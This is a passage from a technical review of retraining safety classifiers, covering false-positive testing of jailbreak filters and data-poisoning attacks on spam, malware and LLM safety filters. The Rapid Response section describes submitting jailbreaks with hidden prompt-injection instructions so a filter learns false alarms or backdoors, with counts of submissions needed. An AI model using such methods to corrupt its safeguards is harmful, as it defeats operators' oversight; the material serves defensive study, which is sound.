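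An early prototype blocked jailbreaks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For a later version aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns
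- a false-positive rate of at most 5% on WildChat prompts with a single turn
- at most 5 points of extra false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse

When the false positive rate is capped, poor training on harmless topics leads to weaker detection. Sharma and colleagues found that including examples generated from the list of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%. They suggest that the classifiers learned to separate harmless prompts more clearly, so the thresholds could be less lenient.

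In tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the guarded system blocked about 95%, compared with 14% for the language model alone. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

False positives were more common on chemistry questions. Of 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat conversations, the language model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on such questions at the same level of robustness.

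Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, in which a probe on the language model sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that considers the prompt and answer together. They tested the system in a shadow deployment, where a new classifier scores live traffic but its decisions don't affect users. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. This figure includes any real attacks, so false alarms were at most that share of traffic.

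The refusal figures of 0.38% and 0.05% are not directly comparable. The 2025 figure is an increase over an unguarded model, although Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate. The two systems also guarded different models and covered different dangers. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The table also shows how many serious weaknesses paid testers found in each system. A weakness counted as serious if it got fairly detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

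| System | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. It also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single discovery, which is weak evidence. If it had been as vulnerable as the system in the row above, testers would still have found at most one weakness about half the time. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth as much compute as that system.

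The table also shows why an operator shouldn't rely on a single benign dataset. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts. On production traffic, one refused almost twice as much as the other, although the two guarded different models and may have received different requests.

Both papers evaluate whole systems in which the model, training data and design changed together. They show that a guarded system can have a low refusal rate, but not how much one round of adversarial retraining changes that rate.

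### How many benign inputs does a test need?

A test with no false positives doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent benign inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, an operator needs about $3/0.0005=6{,}000$ benign inputs with no false positives. Having none in 5,000 conversations would only show that the rate is below about 0.06%.

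In practice, 6,000 inputs are often too few. A classifier with a true rate of 0.02% easily meets the target, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 6,000 inputs without an error. A larger test leaves room for a few false positives:

| False positives seen | Benign inputs needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6,000 |
| 1 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | about 12,600 |
| 3 | about 15,500 |

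The operator should choose the size of the test in advance, because adding inputs until the result looks good invalidates the 95% figure. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are a random sample of benign traffic. Six thousand prompts written from 50 templates contain much less information than 6,000 from different users.

Labeling errors also matter at such low false-positive rates. If 0.1% of the inputs labeled benign are really attacks, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Someone should review every input labeled benign that the new model flags, which is manageable because there will be few of them.

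To compare two versions, the operator should run both on the same inputs and count the disagreements. Suppose the new model flags 30 benign inputs that the old one passes, and the old model flags 10 that the new one passes. The difference is 20, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{30+10}$, or 6.3, so the new model is very likely to be worse on benign inputs. With counts of 3 and 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

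### Testing groups separately

A large random sample can still contain very few inputs from the group most at risk of false positives. If 1% of benign traffic concerns computer security, a test of 6,000 benign inputs will include about 60 from that group. Even if the model flags none of them, the group's false-positive rate could be as high as 5%. The operator has to collect extra examples from such groups, then weight the results by each group's share of traffic to calculate the overall rate.

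Useful groups include people who work with the subject the filter guards against, such as chemists or security engineers. Language, text length and document type are also worth testing. In *PIDS-Bench*, a simple word-based detector flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but none of the medical ones. Harmless prompts containing instructions such as "act as a..." also caused many more false alarms than other prompts.

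Detection rates should also be measured separately for different types of attack. Another detector in *PIDS-Bench* caught over 99% of attacks written in medical, legal or financial language but only 44% of those written in the language of programming. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping regression tests, which check whether a new version has become vulnerable to a particular type of jailbreak even though it looks better overall. Comparing the old and new versions input by input will also reveal negative flips, which are inputs that only the old version classified correctly.

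An average over groups can also hide a remedy's failure on one of them. *PIDS-Bench* added benign prompts to the training data, and one detector's overall false-positive rate on harmless test prompts fell from 38% to 18%. But the additions helped mainly on similar prompts, and the rate on harmless prompts from public collections stayed at 31%.

### Shadow deployment, staged release and rollback

Once the new model passes these tests, the operator can run it in shadow alongside the old one. Suppose that, in a million requests, both models flag the same 4,000 and each flags another 1,000 that the other passes. Their flag rates are identical, but they disagree on 2,000 requests. Reviewing a random sample from each group of 1,000 shows whether the new model has caught more attacks or just replaced one set of false alarms with another.

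A shadow deployment can't show how people respond to the new model's decisions. Attackers don't know which prompts the model would block, so they have no reason to adapt, and legitimate users don't complain about refusals they never see. A staged release tests these responses by letting the model make real decisions for, say, 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone.

The size of each stage determines which problems the operator can detect. If the service receives a million requests a day, 1% of users will send about 10,000. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1.5% would increase false alarms from about 50 to 150 a day, which the operator would easily notice within a day. A rise from 0.05% to 0.1% would add only about five, which could be chance.

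Assigning each account to one version is safer than assigning each request at random, because random assignment lets an attacker resend a prompt until it reaches the version that allows it. An attacker with many accounts can still try both versions, which is one reason to run them side by side only briefly.

Before release, the operator should decide what would trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of the flag rate or the return of an old attack. The old model must be ready to run with its own threshold and the code that prepares its inputs, because a threshold from one version may be useless with another. An update made with LoRA, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment, is easy to remove.

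A rollback also reopens the weakness that the update was meant to fix. In the meantime, the operator could block the known attacks with text patterns, since Peng and colleagues found that these work well on familiar attacks. But patterns can also flag benign requests, so they need a quick test on benign traffic before use.

How long to test depends on the harm an attack can do while the old model stays in service. A month of shadow testing may be reasonable for a planned upgrade but too long when attackers are already using a new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues note that a rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, and may not be enough when a single answer could do serious damage. In that case, the operator may have to release a stricter filter sooner, accept more false alarms for a while, and relax the threshold as test results come in.

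## How can attackers poison retraining data?

Attackers can poison retraining data by sending inputs that the operator will collect, by getting inputs into the data under the wrong label, or by tampering with the old examples that the operator replays. In several experiments, controlling 1% or less of the training data was enough to do serious damage. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss this damage because it affects inputs those tests don't contain.

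### What attackers control and what they want

Anyone who sends inputs to a classifier has some control over the data its operator collects. Controlling labels is harder, but an attacker can do it by fooling the person or program that assigns them. Choosing which old examples to replay usually requires insider access, although an outsider can corrupt the stored examples by poisoning an earlier update. The table gives an example of each combination of control and goal.

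| Attacker controls | General errors | False alarms on one group | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Spam full of everyday words makes a filter block ordinary email | Poisoned jailbreaks make a filter refuse legal questions | Harmless files teach a detector to trust a feature that later appears in malware |
| Labels | Spammers report large amounts of spam as legitimate | A company's rivals report its newsletters as spam | Images with a hidden pattern enter the data under the wrong label |
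| Replay | The model trains on a poor choice of old examples and forgets the rest | Replay leaves out benign requests from one profession | The operator keeps replaying examples that contain the trigger |

False alarms can help an attacker by cutting off a chosen group, such as everyone who asks about a competitor's product. They can also weaken the filter indirectly, because an operator who faces too many false alarms may raise the threshold, which lets more real attacks through (Huang, Chang and colleagues, *Rapid Poison*, 2026).

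### Disguised malware with the wrong label

The same disguised malware can strengthen or poison a detector, depending on how the operator labels the files. Košťál and Jureček (2026) measured both effects in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They used five automatic tools to alter Windows malware so it would evade detection, then added the altered files to the training data for new detectors.

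Their experiment represents an operator who uses a second classifier to label new files. Some files that fool the first classifier will also fool the second and enter the training data as harmless. Košťál and Jureček call the share that fools both the transferability rate:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{files that fool both classifiers}}{\text{files that fool the first classifier}} .$$

They simulated the second classifier by labeling a share $\tau$ of the altered files "benign". At $\tau=0$, every label is correct, as in ordinary adversarial retraining, and at $\tau=1$, every altered file is mislabeled. They tried 11 values of $\tau$ and nine amounts of altered malware, from 0.1% to 20% of the training data. This gave 99 detectors for each of two datasets, one with malware from 17 families and the other with 14 types of malware, such as spyware.

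| | Malware by family | Malware by type |
|---|---|---|
| Altered malware missed by the original detector | 26.1% | 72.9% |
| F1 score of the original detector | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Mislabeling rates at which the new data still helped | up to 10% | up to 20%, and sometimes 30% |

On the family dataset, when altered files, all labeled benign, made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that the detector missed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Adding almost any amount of correctly labeled altered malware lowered that share. At mislabeling rates of 20% or more, every amount tested made the detector clearly worse.

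The F1 score was still 0.996 after the update that made the detector miss 92.8% of altered malware, because the test files for this score hadn't been altered. Even when altered files, all mislabeled, made up 20% of the training data, the score only fell to 0.991. An operator would have to test the detector on correctly labeled altered malware to see the damage.

Such a small share of the data probably has a large effect because the tools leave similar traces in many files. Few other training examples contain those traces, so a few wrong labels can teach the detector to treat the traces as signs of a harmless file. The test malware came from the same tools as the training malware, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the benefit or the damage would carry over to malware disguised with other tools.

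The family results may also exaggerate the effect, because Košťál and Jureček found that the original family detector had overfitted to a narrow set of similar files. It caught only 27.5% of the malware grouped by type, while the detector trained on types caught 87.7% of the malware grouped by family. The researchers also ran the experiment before finding that one tool had produced some duplicate and unaltered files, though they expect this had little effect. A high mislabeling rate also worsened the detector trained on the type dataset, which is more varied.

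An operator can't judge this risk from a labeler's overall accuracy. Suppose a labeler checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are disguised malware. If it mislabels 30 of the disguised files and 70 of the other files, it is 99% accurate overall but wrong on 30% of the disguised malware. In the family experiment, that error rate was high enough to make the new data harmful.

How often the labeler mislabels disguised malware depends partly on how much it differs from the detector. In its developers' tests, one of the tools that Košťál and Jureček used fooled its target detector 54% of the time but commercial antivirus products only about 2% of the time. An independent labeler can therefore help a lot, but an attacker can also target the labeler directly. The developers of another tool reported evading two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time when they targeted those products.

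Many operators also get labels from their users, and attackers can pose as users. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

### Poisoning with correct labels

An attacker can poison a classifier with correctly labeled examples by choosing what those examples contain. Nelson and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) by attacking SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. The attackers sent spam that contained many ordinary words. The operator correctly labeled these messages as spam, so the filter learned to treat the words as signs of spam. Controlling 1% of the training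 messages was enough to make the filter useless.

A simplified filter shows why so few messages can do this. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 legitimate emails and 10,000 spam emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 1% of the legitimate emails and 0.1% of the spam. If the filter assumes the two kinds of email are equally common, it estimates that an email containing "invoice" has a $0.1/(0.1+1)$, or 9%, chance of being spam. The attacker then adds 200 spam emails that all contain the word, about 1% of the training data. The word now appears in 210 of 10,200 spam emails, or 2.06%, and the estimate rises to $2.06/(2.06+1)$, or 67%.

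The same 200 emails can contain thousands of other words, so the attacker can raise the spam scores of all of them at once. The scores of common words rise much less. A word that appears in 20% of legitimate emails and 10% of spam would go from a score of 33% to only 37%. The attack works mainly because a typical email contains several less common words whose scores have changed.

Nelson and colleagues also described a focused version of the attack, which blocks one particular message. For example, an attacker who can guess much of the wording of a competitor's offer sends spam containing the same words. The filter then blocks the offer when it arrives but lets most other email through. This attack is much harder to notice than one that makes the filter block everything.

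Correctly labeled files can plant a backdoor too. Security companies often collect training files from shared feeds that many people contribute to. An attacker can submit harmless files that share an unusual combination of features, and the company correctly labels them as benign. If the detector learns to treat that combination as a sign of harmlessness, the attacker can later add it to malware. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi et al., 2021) demonstrated this attack on detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

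Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that attackers can poison retraining data even when the operator retrains only on submitted attacks, so the attacker never contributes an example labeled "benign".

### Poisoned submissions to Rapid Response

In Rapid Response, a method by Peng and colleagues, the operator has a language model write variants of a few observed jailbreaks, then retrains a filter on them. Huang and colleagues attacked the writing step with prompt injection, submitting jailbreaks with hidden instructions that made the language model write harmless text instead. The operator then trained the filter on this text as examples of attacks.

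The poisoned submissions were real jailbreaks, so checking them wouldn't have revealed a labeling error. A language model rated 97% of them as harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary submissions. The errors arose later, when the operator assumed that every variant of an attack was also an attack. Peng and colleagues produced some harmless variants by accident, while Huang and colleagues produced them on purpose and chose what they contained.

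The filter was Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the one Peng and colleagues used. The training data consisted of 3,000 benign WildChat prompts and 3,000 generated jailbreaks, with 1,000 of each of three types. Each type started from 300 observed jailbreaks, so the model wrote an average of $\alpha=1000/300$, or about 3.3, variants of each one. To poison a share $p$ of $N$ training examples, an attacker needs

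$$r=\frac{pN}{\alpha}=\frac{0.01\times 6000}{1000/300}=18$$

submissions. These 18 led to between 54 and 72 generated examples, or about 1% of the training data. The true share was somewhat lower because the hidden instructions didn't always work.

Each submission gives an attacker more influence when the operator starts with fewer observed attacks. In the main experiment by Peng and colleagues, the filter learned from one observed example of each attack type, plus variants of that example, so a single poisoned submission could affect every variant of its type. Proliferation is also most useful when real examples are scarce.

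#### False alarms on a chosen target

With about 1% of the training data poisoned, the filter flagged at least 90% of harmless questions in a chosen format and between 47% and 98% of those on a chosen subject. Without poisoning, the false-positive rates were close to zero. The table gives results on MMLU, the general knowledge test. JSON, HTML and YAML are ways of structuring text for computers.

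| Target | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 91% |
| Multiple choice | 100% |
| JSON, HTML or YAML (separate attacks) | 100% each |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High school biology | 47% |

The format attacks worked almost as well on GPQA, the harder test, although the hidden instructions used material from MMLU. The filter had therefore learned to react to the format and not just to particular questions. Most of the attacks affected little besides their target. The exception among the format attacks was the one on multiple choice, which also made the filter flag 22% of plain-text questions and 23% of those in YAML. The subject attacks raised the false-positive rate on other subjects to an average of 4.7%. The attack on econometrics had the widest effect on other subjects, probably because econometrics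 overlaps with other quantitative subjects.

Huang and colleagues also targeted the names of AI assistants. In two of their training setups, a filter poisoned against ChatGPT flagged 95% and 98% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT. It also flagged fewer than 12% of questions about Claude in one setup and roughly 19% in the other. In a third setup, with smaller training batches, a filter poisoned against Gemini flagged 98% of questions about Gemini, but also 47% of those about Claude and 56% of those about ChatGPT.

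Even this less precise attack would be hard to find in a random sample of traffic, because the poisoned filters in the third setup flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Resetting the threshold on such a sample wouldn't help much either, because the sample's overall flag rate would barely change. An operator would notice the problem only by testing questions about each product separately.

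The results for general queries are less clear. In its introduction, *Rapid Poison* reports a false-positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned. Its more detailed results, on four sets of ordinary user prompts, show rates of 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. The 39% to 50% range is safer to rely on because it refers to named test sets. Judging by that range, a broad attack seems to need more poisoned data than a targeted one, although either result would make a filter unusable.

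In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the filter miss most of the harmful requests that contained it.

#### How well two defences worked

Huang and colleagues first tried having a screening model inspect each submission before another language model wrote variants of it. The screening model missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of ordinary jailbreaks. Its miss rate was highest for submissions that targeted coding prompts (24.1%) and multiple-choice questions (18.5%).

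Screening forces an attacker to send more poisoned submissions but doesn't rule out the attack. If each one has a 10.3% chance of getting through, the attacker would need to send about 175 to get 18 accepted. At the 24.1% rate, about 75 would be enough. An operator might notice that many attempts if they investigate flagged submissions rather than just discarding them.

Cleaning the submissions worked less well. Of the poisoned submissions that the screening model caught, 35% were empty after cleaning and another 56% still contained traces of the hidden instructions. Discarding a suspicious submission is therefore safer than repairing it, though the operator loses a real jailbreak to learn from.

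The second defence was to generate the variants with a different language model, SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. SecAlign did not follow the hidden instructions, and the false-positive rate in the attack on professional law fell from 98% to 0%.

This is a strong result, but Huang and colleagues tested only one target, using attacks they had written in advance and hadn't adapted to SecAlign or the screening model. They note that other researchers have used adaptive attacks to defeat SecAlign and several detection methods. The 0% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the defence would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying new versions.

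Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would leave some risk. Huang and colleagues also poisoned the filter without hidden instructions, by rewording the jailbreaks to mention the target. With 1% of the data poisoned, the filter flagged between 6% and 9.5% of harmless questions about the three assistants. That is far below 98%, but much higher than most operators would accept for a whole group of requests.

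### Attacks on remedies for forgetting

Replay, distillation and weight penalties help a model keep what it learned earlier. An attacker can try to defeat these methods or use them to make the model retain something harmful. Most experiments on these attacks come from continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks, and use small images rather than spam or malware.

#### Choosing what the model replays

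*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who controls only which stored examples a model replays. The insider can't change the images, labels or model weights, but can read the labels and a record of how badly the model did on each stored example. An attacker who took over the software that selects replay data would have this access.

The insider also has to pass an audit that checks the number of replayed examples and the mix of classes. If $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ among the replayed examples and $p_{0,c}$ is its share in the stored data, one version of the audit requires

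$$\frac12\sum_c\lvert p_c-p_{0,c}\rvert\le\delta .$$

The quantity on the left is the total variation distance. With ten equally common classes and the limit $\delta=0.1$ from the experiments, the insider could stop replaying one class and double the share of another without exceeding the limit. A second version of the audit applies the same limit to the KL divergence, which rules out that change.

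The table shows the final accuracy over all tasks for a network with plain replay and a memory of 500 images. CORe50 contains 50 household objects, and the TinyImageNet test used 100 classes.

| Images | No attack | Attack under the KL limit | Attack under the total variation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 29.3% | 25.1% |
| CORe50 | 55.4% | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
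| TinyImageNet | 17.0% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

The attack reduced the network's accuracy by roughly 40% to 60%. More advanced replay methods didn't prevent this. On CIFAR-10, the best method's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 34.2% under the KL limit. Attacks under the total variation limit often did slightly more damage but were easier to detect, because they concentrated the changes in a few classes.

The change in class mix may not explain all of this damage. In the total variation test with plain replay on CIFAR-10, 95% of replay batches shifted the class mix by no more than about 5% of the permitted distance. With $\delta=0.1$, that is about half a percentage point, or less than one image in a batch of 50, which seems unlikely to cause a 25-point drop in accuracy. The insider also chose which images to replay within each class, which the audit didn't check.

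The same weakness could matter more for a malware or spam detector, which has only two classes. An insider could replace every example of one old attack with examples of another without changing the balance between attacks and benign inputs. Dai and colleagues found that a network can quickly lose its defence against an attack that is missing from an update. An audit therefore needs to count examples by attack family as well as by class.

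An outsider has less control but can still decide when to release each new attack. Sharshar and colleagues list harmful ordering of tasks as a separate kind of attack on continual learning. Dai and colleagues found that the order of attacks affected final robustness in their experiments, although nobody had chosen the order to do harm.

#### Poisoning generated examples

Some operators can't store old data and instead train a generative model to recreate it. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) shows how an attacker can exploit this to plant a problem that stays hidden until the classifier is updated. The attacker can change the training data for the current task but has no access to the classifier, the generator or the images it recreates, and so trains substitute models to prepare the attack.

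The poisoned images carry wrong labels and faint patterns that differ from image to image. The classifier learns to make mistakes only when such a pattern is present, so it still does well on ordinary images from the current task. The generator mostly fails to reproduce the patterns but keeps the wrong labels. When the operator later replays the generator's images, the classifier trains on what look like ordinary images with wrong labels and starts to misclassify real ordinary images.

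A poisoned classifier that learned handwritten digits two at a time was nearly 100% accurate on each pair while learning it. Once it moved on to the next pair, its accuracy on earlier pairs fell to about 25%, and by then the original training data was gone. Without poisoning, accuracy on earlier pairs stayed high. Mislabeling 25% of the images would have been much easier to notice, because accuracy on the current pair fell below 20% from the second pair onwards.

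In these experiments, 25% of the images had wrong labels and another 15% had patterns but correct labels, which is much more poison than in the malware or Rapid Response studies. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell to about 30% when 15% of the images were mislabeled, but stayed above 70% when 5% were.

A separate test with 5% mislabeled gave a very different result. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 90% to 35%, even though the attacker's substitute classifier had a different design from the real one, which should have made the attack harder. With two such different results, it is hard to say how much damage a 5% attack would normally do. On CIFAR-10, the larger amount of poison reduced accuracy on earlier tasks to 0%, the same as with no replay.

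Kang and colleagues also tried filtering out unusual generated images before the classifier trained on them. Filtering helped a little, and it helped most when it removed about as many images as the attacker had poisoned. Accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%, because the poisoned generator had learned a mixture of correct and incorrect images for each class, so the incorrect ones no longer stood out.

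#### Making the model remember a backdoor

An attacker can also benefit from methods that prevent forgetting. If a model learns a backdoor during one update, these methods may preserve it through later ones. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, tested this with EWC, which penalises changes to important weights.

The network learned five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different order. The attacker could alter training data but not access the weights. The first task's training data was clean, but 1% of the training images in later tasks carried a small pattern and a false label. The table shows accuracy on the first task after training on all five, with the pattern added to different shares of the first task's test images. Without poisoning, accuracy was 97.8%.

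| First-task test images with the pattern | All four later tasks poisoned | Only the last two poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| 25% | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 68.6% | 90.4% |

The first row shows that the network had not forgotten the first task, despite the paper's title. It made the additional errors only on images with the pattern. When half the test images had the pattern, overall accuracy was 68.6%. If the other half were still 98.0% correct, accuracy on images with the pattern was $2\times68.6-98.0$, or about 39%. The same calculation gives about 83% when the attacker poisoned only the last two tasks, so poisoning more tasks had a much stronger effect.

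In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) used a pattern too faint for people to see. They attacked three methods that penalise changes to weights and two that replay generated images, again by poisoning 1% of the training data for later tasks. Here each task was to classify rotated digits. Accuracy on the first task fell from 87–88% to 10–11% with the weight penalties, and from 96–97% to 11–12% with generative replay. Accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed.

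These figures come from tests in which every first-task image carried the pattern, except images of the digit the attacker wanted the network to output. They therefore measure how well the backdoor worked, not how much the network would forget in normal use. The attack on generative replay also required more access, because the attacker needed first-task images to insert into later tasks.

The generative replay results probably differ from those of Kang and colleagues, whose generator lost most of the attacker's patterns, because the patterns were different. Umer and Polikar used the same pattern on every image and added it again in each later task. Kang and colleagues found that generators reproduce a fixed pattern reliably but tend to lose patterns that vary with the image.

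Poisoned new data can also reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary old inputs. Sharshar and colleagues describe BrainWash, a 2024 method that makes limited changes to the current task's training data so that the model forgets earlier tasks. It is particularly effective against EWC. EWC's penalty can limit how far important weights move, but it works the same way whether the new data is legitimate or poisoned.

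The attacks by Kang and colleagues and by Umer and colleagues all depend on wrong labels in the training data. An operator could make these attacks much harder for an outsider by labeling collected inputs carefully. But the operator would also have to check the labels of generated examples, because in the Rapid Response experiments the submissions had correct labels and the examples generated from them did not.

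## How can poisoning be prevented or contained?

An operator can try to keep poisoned examples out of the training data, limit their effect during training, or restore an earlier model after discovering the damage. Each defence assumes something about the attacker, such as that they control few accounts or that their examples look unusual. Limiting how much each source can contribute works only if the operator also counts examples generated from that source's submissions. Adversarial training protects against some kinds of poisoning but makes a model more vulnerable to others.

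### Controls before training

A provenance record shows which account sent each training example, when it arrived, who or what labeled it and, for a generated example, which submission it is based on. An operator needs this record to limit sources and to remove poisoned examples later, but it doesn't stop an attack by itself.

| Control | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | The operator can tell sources apart | One attacker uses many accounts, or a shared feed hides who sent a file |
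| Independent labeling | The labeler makes different mistakes from the classifier | The attacker fools both, or poisons with correctly labeled examples |
| Quarantine (holding new inputs back for days or weeks) | Better evidence about the inputs will arrive in the meantime | The poison still looks legitimate at the end |
| Removing near-duplicates | Poisoned examples resemble each other | A language model words each one differently |
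| Limits on each source's share | New accounts are hard to get | Accounts are cheap, or the operator counts only submissions |

Counting only submissions can badly underestimate a source's influence. Suppose an operator collects 1,000 jailbreaks and accepts at most 10, or 1%, from any account. One account sends 10 jailbreaks of a new type. The operator has no other examples of this type, so it generates 30 training examples from each, or 300 in total. It generates another 2,700 from the other 990 jailbreaks and adds 3,000 benign prompts. Of the 6,000 training examples, 300, or 5%, come from that one account's submissions.

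A 1% limit applied after proliferation would allow 60 examples from this account, or six per submission. Even that may be too many, because Huang and colleagues made a filter flag nearly all harmless questions in a chosen format by poisoning about 1% of its data. A 0.1% limit would allow six examples in total, which may be too few to teach the filter a genuine new attack. The operator's testers could instead write their own examples of the same type of attack and generate variants from those, so that the filter learns the technique without training on the attacker's text.

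The limit should also consider sampling weights. If new attacks make up 20% of every training batch and one account sent all of them, that account supplies 20% of the filter's training data, however few distinct examples it sent.

### Testing each example's effect

The reject-on-negative-impact test, which Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters, checks whether a new example makes a small model worse:

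1. The operator draws a small training set and a validation set from trusted data.
2. It trains one model on the training set, and another on the same set plus the new example.
3. It compares the two models' accuracy on the validation set.
4. It repeats this with several random draws and averages the difference.
5. It rejects the example if the average loss of accuracy is above a chosen limit.

The test suits attacks in which a single example does widespread damage, such as a spam email containing thousands of ordinary words. However, the model has to be quick to train, because testing 1,000 examples separately with five draws takes 5,000 training runs, plus five without a new example.

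Testing examples one at a time can miss poison that works only in combination. Suppose a filter gives a harmless question log-odds of −1 of being an attack, and training on each poisoned example raises this by 0.05. One example raises it to −0.95, which changes no decision, so each example passes the test on its own. Together, 21 examples raise it to 0.05, and the filter flags the question. Testing examples in batches can reveal the combined effect, but one bad example may then cause the operator to reject a whole batch of good ones.

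Batches don't help if the damage affects only a small group. If 10 of 5,000 validation prompts are about econometrics, a filter that starts flagging all 10 loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A backdoor may cause no loss of accuracy, because the validation set doesn't contain the trigger.

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured this difference on small sets of handwritten digits and clothing images. They put a white square on 5% of the training images and labeled them falsely. The resulting backdoor worked on 96.7% to 100% of test images with the square, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points. Random false labels on 5% of the images lowered accuracy by up to 5.2 points, which made them easier to notice in some models. An accuracy test on the entire poisoned batch could therefore miss the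 backdoor.

The test can also reject genuine attacks. Training on a correctly labeled attack that closely resembles benign inputs may cause a few extra false alarms, and a validation set without similar attacks won't show the benefit. The operator should therefore include new attacks from a trusted source in the validation set and measure the effect on each group separately.

### Looking for unusual examples

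Other filters look for examples that a trained network represents differently from the rest of their class. The spectral signatures method takes the network's internal features $\phi(x_i)$ for each example in a class, finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most, and gives each example the score

$$s_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the features. The operator removes the examples with the highest scores.

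Suppose the features of ordinary examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the class is poisoned and shifted by 10 in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to $1+0.05\times0.95\times10^2=5.75$, so the method easily finds the direction. Poisoned examples then have an average score of about 91, compared with 1.25 for ordinary ones. If the shift is only 1, the variance rises to 1.05, and the method may not find the direction.

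Activation clustering uses the same kind of features but divides each class into groups of similar examples. A small, separate group may be poisoned. Both methods assume that poisoned examples are a minority and that the network represents them differently from clean ones.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested both filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, on CIFAR-10. Against feature collision, in which the attacker alters training images until the network represents them almost like one chosen target image, both cut the attack's success from 100% to 0% with little change in accuracy. They failed against backdoors that used a small patch. A noisy patch worked 69.9% of the time without a defence, 68.6% with spectral signatures and 79.7% with activation clustering. The filters also lowered clean accuracy from about 92% to 77%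 and 81%. In these comparisons, the researchers gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which an operator wouldn't know.

Filters can be even worse at detecting poison when the network has been adversarially trained. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) tested two filters on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The poisoned images were correctly labeled and all came from one class. The filters found about 50% of the poison when it made up 5% of the training data, about 10% when it made up 1%, and about 5% when it made up 0.5%.

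These rates are close to what guessing would achieve. Each CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the images, so poisoning 5% of the whole dataset within one class means poisoning half of that class. About 50% of images picked at random from the class would therefore be poisoned. With falsely labeled poison and normal training, the same filters found 82% and 100% of the poison at the 5% level. Both the type of poison and the training differed, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the filters to fail.

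Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a mathematical reason why some effective poison is hard to detect. His analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which bases predictions on how similar an input is to the training examples. It measures the poison's trace by how sharply the loss changes as the input changes. For a tight group of poisoned examples, this trace is

$$\Lambda=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2 ,$$

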